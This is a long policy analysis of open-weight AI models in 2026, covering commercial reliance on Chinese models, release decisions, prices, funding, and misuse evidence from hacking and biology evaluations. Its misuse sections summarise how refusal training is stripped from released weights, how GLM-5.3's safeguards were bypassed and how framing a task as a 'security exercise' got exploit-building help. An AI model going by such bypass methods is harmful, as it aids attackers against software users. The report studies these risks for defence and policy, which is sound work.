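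Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

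DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The count includes families that DoorDash had spent as little as $5,000 on running, so it doesn't by itself show heavy reliance. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

Quality was an attraction as well as cost. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model was both cheaper and "better quality", as Fortune (2026) reported. 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026) reports that DoorDash had added Kimi K2.6 to its code-review system, and that the combination worked better than American models alone. Fortune also mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools entirely for DeepSeek's, a clear case of a closed developer losing a customer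 to an open model. Airbnb is a less clear case because Qwen is one of 13 AI models it uses, according to the Lowy Institute.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so sales figures don't include their use of these models. They can also put pressure on the prices of closed models without helping to pay for the next open one.

The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is weak on cost, because DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, without removing any physical equipment. It is stronger on traceability, because a company can rename and retrain a model and put it inside a product, as Anysphere did, and its customers may never find out where the model came from.

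Three companies are too few to show how common this is. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", and they wrote to DoorDash after Fang publicly praised Moonshot. The chairmen are also promoting policies that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and create a national effort to build American open-weight models. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry political and say it would raise costs for American companies. Neither side is neutral, but the details about Airbnb and DoorDash are hard to dismiss because they come from the companies themselves.

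### Who publishes weights and who withholds them

Companies that use open models depend on developers continuing to publish them, and several developers have changed their minds about doing so. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of spam and offensive output, and released them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed and published no comparable open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in August 2026, 51% were open in some form.

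Meta has changed course most often. It led the field with Llama but never released Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family. In spring 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model and described it as unsuitable for open release. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, and said it would release the weights later. At the launch, Mark Zuckerberg called for the US to lower barriers to open models so that American ones could compete with Chinese ones, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

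On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced another release, this time with weights. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave it extra safety training before release. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed for security and performance reasons.

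Alibaba has released the weights of some models and withheld those of others. In August it published the small Qwen 3.8 27B under the permissive Apache licence and its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, under a more restrictive one. In November, Bloomberg reported, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction that developers with better models are more likely to keep them closed.

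Moonshot is the main exception. It published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing them, although each was its best model at the time. But K3 came with a stricter licence than K2. DeepSeek may become more cautious as well. Yicai reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had adopted a risk policy requiring a stricter review of its strongest models before open release.

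More open-weight models from outside China became available towards the end of the year. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. A year earlier Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, had said of a model, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has not explained the change, but it sells cloud computing to people who run open models and had signed the July letter supporting them.

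RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". IBM uses them to sell consulting, Nvidia to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google to bring customers to their clouds. Meta can pay for them with advertising revenue. These companies can afford to give models away for years, but they can also stop when doing so is no longer profitable. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable business to fund their models, which makes their releases more surprising and perhaps less likely to continue.

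Delays in publishing weights may provide an early warning. According to RedMonk, Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks most of these delays were once due to safety reviews but are now due to commercial reasons.

### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

Open weights have not prevented concentration on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's two most popular models processed 42.2% of all tokens in the week to 6 December, which alone would add about 1,780 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) based on tokens. An HHI based on each developer's share of requests is between about 1,800 and 2,000. It rises to at least 4,100 if companies under the same government count as one, because Chinese and American companies together handle more than 90% of requests.

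Grouping companies by country makes little sense when the concern is prices. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a diverse group of Chinese developers, and they compete hard with one another. Grouping them makes more sense when the concern is continued supply, since one government decision, such as the limits on foreign access that Beijing has reportedly considered, could affect them all. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. RedMonk puts the size of one such fund at $8 billion, though it doubts that "price dumping" is the right term for giving models away.

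Relying on a Chinese open model is still less risky in one respect than relying on an American closed one. When US export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, customers lost access immediately. If Beijing stopped all new releases, Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it already has. It would lose only future improvements, which matter much less for summarising support calls than for tasks that need the most capable models.

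Running a model on American servers also keeps customers' data away from the developer, but it does not reveal what the developer trained into the model. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Users can look for such behaviour and try to train it away, but they cannot be sure of finding it all.

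The effect of avoiding Chinese models is easier to estimate. By Raschka's calculation, a company that insisted on an American open-weight model in early December had to accept Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months further behind the closed frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lag seems minor for a bank or a government office with security concerns, but more serious for a start-up that sells a coding tool. In its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China worries that American companies have to choose between expensive closed models from home and cheap, capable ones from China. Companies willing to use Ergo can avoid that choice by accepting a lag of roughly three months, if Amazon keeps releasing open-weight models.

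In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert predicted that Chinese open developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. He also expected American open models to regain ground slowly from early 2027. Meta's and Amazon's releases fit this second prediction, though neither company has committed to a series of open models.

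So open weights have replaced some dependence on three American companies with dependence on a few Chinese ones. Customers can end this new dependence more easily, because they keep the models they have downloaded and can often switch to others quickly. But the supply of new models may be less secure, since much of it relies on companies that lose money and on a government that could change its policy.

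### Prices and revenue

Prices and revenue give a mixed picture of whether open models are weakening the leaders' market power.

Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model matching GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Open models contributed to the fall, but so did better chips, more efficient software and cheap closed models such as OpenAI's. GPT-4 is also far less capable than the leading companies' most expensive models. The premium that customers still pay for Claude Opus 5.5 over Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better indicator of market power than the fall in the price of GPT-4-level models.

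DeepSeek then more than doubled its output prices on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first increase in list prices by an open-model developer. Other hosts of DeepSeek's published weights should in theory have undercut it, but rising costs may have made that difficult, since rents for AI chips were going up in 2026. The old prices may also have been below DeepSeek's costs, in which case some of the earlier pressure on closed companies came from subsidy and would not last. Customers did not leave in large numbers, and DeepSeek was far ahead on OpenRouter by November, though with newer models that may have had different prices.

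The leaders' revenue grew while open models improved. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August at an annual rate of more than $65 billion. Yicai reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, about 15 times the company's quarterly average in 2025. Anthropic spent the equivalent of a little under 60% of its revenue that quarter on compute and infrastructure, whereas in 2025 it spent more on compute alone than it earned. The figures come from different sources and may not cover the same costs, but a company losing customers to free substitutes would not normally see such an improvement.

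OpenAI has done less well. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Comparing the two companies' totals would exaggerate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic's total includes sales through partners in full and OpenAI's does not, as Axios explained in October.

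These figures suggest that open models have not yet broken the leaders' market power. Anthropic has grown very fast, and customers still pay it more than they would pay for a good open model. But open models may still have had an effect. If an open model takes 30% of all use while total use triples, the closed companies' sales still more than double. Without the open model, they might have sold more or charged more, or they might have sold less, because cheap models encourage people to build products that later need a better model.

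OpenAI's flat autumn doesn't prove the opposite either. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared during those two months, but OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google, and customers who left for Claude or Gemini were still using closed models. OpenRouter's data on spending by task could help separate these explanations. If open models are responsible, closed models should lose the most spending in tasks where an open model has just caught up, and little elsewhere. A researcher could check this after each major release, although the result would apply only to OpenRouter's customers.

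## What safety tests and attack reports show about misuse

Open-weight models can now do serious hacking work, and their safeguards do little to prevent it. British officials have linked a marked rise in cyberattacks since September 2026 to both cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed models, but they don't say how much each contributed. The evidence on biological weapons is more limited and comes from tests rather than attacks.

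### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, ban suspicious customers and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these options permanently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible.

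A model's training to refuse dangerous requests stays in the weights, but users can often reverse it easily. According to the blog jyn.dev, a version of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was circulating without its refusals about a week after release.

### Marginal risk

A model that can help an attacker does not necessarily add to the harm, because the attacker may already have other help. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

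marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The harm that would occur without the release includes attacks using ordinary hacking tools, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards attackers have bypassed. If the new model is released, any help it gives defenders reduces the resulting harm.

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year with the tools they have. A new open model would allow 100 more, but defenders could use it to stop 40, so its marginal risk is 60 attacks a year. If a competitor would publish an equally capable model four months later anyway, the release adds only about 20 attacks in total.

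However, every developer can reason this way. If each release adds 6% to the number of attacks, ten releases raise the number from 1,000 to about 1,790, although no developer thinks its own release has done much harm. Comparing each release with models that are already public is fair to each developer but can hide a large increase over time.

A Lawfare article argues that limits on closed models achieve little because attackers already get so much help from open ones. It cites an evaluation in which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 competed with leading closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. That gap matters because those are the skills in which the best closed models improved most in 2026.

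### How well open models can hack

Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI tested it on 70 short tasks, which included finding flaws in programs and solving cryptography problems. With five attempts at each task, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

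Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results probably overstate the abilities of both open and closed models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the model well behind newer closed models.

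| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' outer filters switched off, so ordinary customers might not get the same results. Judging marginal risk would require comparing GLM-5.2 with the version of GPT-5.5 available to criminals, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

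GLM-5.3 followed in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In simulations run by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

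Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag behind closed models than AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 do. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The scores come from a version of Epoch's capability index that combines about 15 hacking benchmarks.

Anthropic's research suggests that GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier than Epoch's estimate implies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, Epoch's estimate would put the model at the frontier level of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Both findings can be right, because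 a model may be able to do the same kind of work as another without doing it as well or as often. Epoch also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a model could match the trend and still be well behind Mythos Preview.

Open models also make attack attempts cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

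### Turning security fixes into attacks

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment for Epoch AI that tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay, known as the patch gap.

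The model received only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and had up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of compute for each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A real attacker might spend less, but the first success would still cost far more than $1,000. They also spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

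Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. These results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted whole releases. But GLM-5.3 added to the risk mainly by making the skill available to people Anthropic would have turned away.

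Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused. The hosts were partly at fault. Many people rent the largest open models from hosts, which can log requests and ban customers just as OpenAI can. Stricter hosts could stop some of the less capable attackers, but not those with enough chips to run the models themselves.

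### Worst-case tests and biological risk

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology.

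This is a better test than asking the released model dangerous questions, because determined users can retrain the model too. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it relied partly on comparing it with models that were already public, a comparison that can hide a gradual increase in risk. The result is also weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

In a newer test by CAISI, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be. Lack of general knowledge is unlikely to be the main limit on their usefulness, since GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, about the same as Opus 4.8. But making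 a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer that cannot rely on refusals can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the pre-training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, while safeguards added after pre-training usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

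However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering should help most when the information is hard to find. The study also does not show how well filtering would work against an attacker with more resources or on a larger model. The study's 300 million tokens are less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study.

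Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot removed cyberattack material when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than 80% of the improvement. Since K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, Moonshot presumably could not remove what K3 had learned in pre-training. Based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought the filtered model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting security fixes.

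Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score on a test that customers might look at. But the result suggests that a developer can't make a model very good at software work and bad at hacking just by leaving out the obvious material.

### Whether distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards

Distillation copies only what appears in the teacher model's outputs. A student model could learn to refuse if its training data contained refusals, but a developer looking for useful answers has good reason to remove them. Classifiers and customer bans are separate from the teacher model, so distillation cannot copy them.

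The direct evidence is limited but points the same way. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a safety-trained Llama model made that model less safe.

Zhipu's models are a less certain example. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu trained on Claude's answers, Claude's safeguards did not carry over to Zhipu's models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and so stands to benefit from this result, but Epoch also encountered no resistance in its experiment.

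GLM-5.2 shows that a developer accused of distillation can still add safeguards of its own. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. In another test, it did all ten exploit-building tasks without refusing. The model apparently recognised malicious intent when users stated it, but a competent attacker has no reason to do so.

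Researchers could separate the effect of distillation from the developer's other choices by training students from the same base model on one teacher's answers, with and without its refusals. They could then compare how the students handled dangerous requests. If including the refusals made a large difference, careful distillation could preserve at least some safeguards, though anyone with the student's weights could still remove them.

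### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Many of the attackers use programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks, and security testers originally built them for legitimate work. The NCSC said attackers could run them cheaply because of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

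The NCSC did not say what share of attackers used open models and what share bought resold access to Claude or GPT, which matters a lot to the case against open weights. If most used open models, stricter rules on releases might have slowed the increase. Closed companies would need to police their customers better if most attackers bought resold access.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, also leaves the question open. It describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Under an executive order, the FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The notice focuses on a framework called ARTEX and lists signs of its use, such as bursts of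 traffic and telltale file names. Those signs can identify the framework but not the AI model it runs on.

ARTEX also shows that a developer achieves little by withdrawing software that people have already downloaded. Its code appeared in July and disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November, 90% of which researchers first saw after the withdrawal. Some of these panels belong to legitimate testers. Released model weights are at least as hard to recall, although they are much harder to run than a program like ARTEX.

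There were earlier signs that criminals wanted both kinds of model. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A month later, Axios reported that underground markets were selling access to models with their safeguards bypassed (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Neither report shows how many attacks followed.

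Closed companies' records can't show how misuse divides between open and closed models, because they cover only closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid detection. Investigators who seize an attacker's server might find evidence of which kind the attacker used, such as a model's weights or passwords for a hosted service. Counting such evidence across many cases would give a rough breakdown.

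The NCSC's description of the attacks also bears on marginal risk, because the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the frameworks gave them no tools that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, cost and persistence. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Restrictions on future open models would do little to stop attacks of this kind, because they don't need the best model available and attackers could keep using the weights they already had.

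### Amodei's position and the open letter

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, three days after the date of the open letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese ones. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use the models for crime, so such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping misuse.

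Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them, and misuse is his second concern. He proposes to tighten controls on chip sales to China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

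The tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest that Amodei's third proposal is technically possible. Institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have all measured these models' hacking ability, and AISI and CAISI agreed closely on GLM-5.2. But CAISI published its results 22 days after Zhipu released the model. To affect the decision to release a model, testers would need the weights beforehand, and Amodei concedes that China would have to take part. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models, but it leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

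*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, so a Chinese developer may accept some delay. But two weeks gives everyone else very little time to prepare, and the released model still had weak safeguards. A required test would also have to follow OpenAI's worst-case approach and evaluate the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them from an open model.

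Amodei's other two proposals would probably slow Chinese developers in general, including their work on harmless models that limit what Anthropic can charge. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, have accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei denies this is his aim. His motives matter less than the effects, and the critics are right that these controls would reduce competition as well as risk. Required testing is easier to defend because a harmless model could pass.

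*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need comparable models. Some evidence supports this argument, and some supports Amodei's doubts about it.

The best example supporting the letter is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help. The security company Graphistry also recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, and Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Even Epoch's experiment helped defenders, because GLM-5.3 exploited an unpublished flaw that Mozilla could then fix.

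The letter is also right that closed models are not safe by default. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

But the largest known gain for defenders came from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the organisations it gave access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the company's improved methods for directing the models and filtering their results,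 so the new model does not explain all of the increase.

Even with equally good models, attackers may have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

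### Whether a lag of months gives defenders enough time

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare only if they can use the stronger model before attackers have an equivalent. If open models follow after six months, and defenders need two months to get access and two more to find and fix a flaw, they have two months left to get the fix to everyone. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself every week, but far too little for a hospital machine that nobody has updated in years.

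Software makers seem to have used the time well. Martin reported in late September that they had issued fixes at record rates for several months without a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks rose that autumn, but the NCSC's account suggests that they mainly exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. Defenders had used the head start to find unknown flaws in widely used software, but the attackers targeted organisations that had neglected basic security. A longer lag would not have helped those organisations much, because they had already had years to fix these weaknesses.

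Fixing more flaws also gives attackers more opportunities, because a public fix can show them the flaw before users have installed the update. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build such an attack. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow. They recommend that developers keep each fix private until it is ready to ship.

On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If both models are closed, as the strongest models in AISI's tests always were up to July, and open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model would reach that level by spring or summer 2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from its past measurements whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps in capability.

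In biology, a few months would be of little use. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Software updates, by contrast, can be installed overnight. Testing before release is therefore more important for biology than for hacking, even though there is weaker evidence that current open models would help a biological attacker.

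The head start also gives the leading companies more power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview early, and Mozilla was among those that benefited. A public body, rather than the companies, could manage the list of trusted defenders, which would answer part of the open letter's argument without publishing dangerous weights. But an organisation left off the list would still depend on someone else's decision, and open weights would be its only way around that decision.

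## What governments and foundations fund, and whether distillation changes the case

Very few governments or foundations can pay for a frontier model. A $100 million budget is large for a foundation, but it would have covered only about nine days of Anthropic's spending on research and training compute in 2025. The argument for distillation is that if a small team can use it to get close to frontier performance cheaply, funders with modest budgets should stop trying to match frontier training runs and instead pay for distilled open models, data, hosting and testing.

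Even if the premise is true, the advice may not follow. Companies already give away good small models, so a funder who pays for another may add little. Some funders also want independence from foreign developers, which distillation can't provide.

### What funders have paid for

Most public programmes pay for new models. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes South Korea's programme, a tournament in which the government gave five teams chips, data and money for recruiting, and planned to drop the weakest every six months until two were left. Teams must train from scratch, and may use open-source parts only if they reset the weights and retrain them on their own data, according to a government rule quoted by Asia Business Daily. Naver, an internet company, lost its place because its model used image and sound components from Alibaba's Qwen.

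The European Union is funding several models at once. ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* describes a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres that is building multilingual models with open data and code. Another EU-backed team trained the model described in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission chose a third group, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's joint supercomputing body, will give the group time on public supercomputers as its prize.

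Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026). EPFL's *Apertus* lists the model's funding. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia are paying the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that develops OLMo, to build fully open models for scientists.

Singapore adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages (TechNode, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to other people's compute, data and models. NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run.

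Foundations have mostly not funded model training. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) covers the launch of Current AI, which makes grants for AI "public goods". One of its main areas is locally relevant data, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. Ten American foundations set up Humanity AI to give people a stake in how AI develops, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that its first grants went to areas such as civics and journalism. Konwinski's Laude Institute funds applied research in health, science, civic discourse and worker retraining, according to its *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026).

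| Programme | Began | Money or compute | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's language models | December 2023 | S$70 million ($51 million) | Several SEA-LION models | TechNode |
| NAIRR | 2024 | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | Resources for more than 800 research projects | NSF, San Diego Supercomputer Center |
| Current AI | February 2025 | $400 million, with a goal of $2.5 billion | Makes grants | Fortune |
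| OpenEuroLLM | Early 2025 | €37.4 million, plus over 10 million GPU-hours | Datasets and small research models by March 2026 | ELLIS Tübingen, OpenEuroLLM (2025) |
| Korea's tournament | June 2025 | About $350 million | Four open models in July 2026 | Kan and colleagues |
| NSF and Nvidia grant to Ai2 | 2025 | $152 million | Models for video and text; a new computing cluster | NSF |
| Apertus | First release September 2025 | Over 10 million GPU-hours, plus university funds | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, an update and a compact series | EPFL, CSCS |
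| Humanity AI | 2025 | $500 million over five years | More than $18 million in first grants | MacArthur Foundation, Ford Foundation |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | February 2026 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Winner chosen in June 2026 | EuroHPC JU |
| Laude's Moonshots | April 2026 (awards) | $4.1 million in first grants | 25 research teams | Laude Institute |
| Germany's Next Frontier AI | July 2026 (finalists) | €125 million | Ten teams chosen | SPRIND (2026) |

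The largest sum is about €30 billion, which Xinhua reported in November 2026 as the cost of seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, that the EU intends to build. The ATOM Project, Nathan Lambert's campaign for American open models, has no money to give out, and Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* asks others to fund such models.

### How the publicly funded models score

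Korea allows the most direct comparison with the frontier. Its best model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), while the leading closed models scored 61 to 63. The government's target was 95% of frontier performance, which would have required a score above 57. Alibaba's free Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, scored 52 that month.

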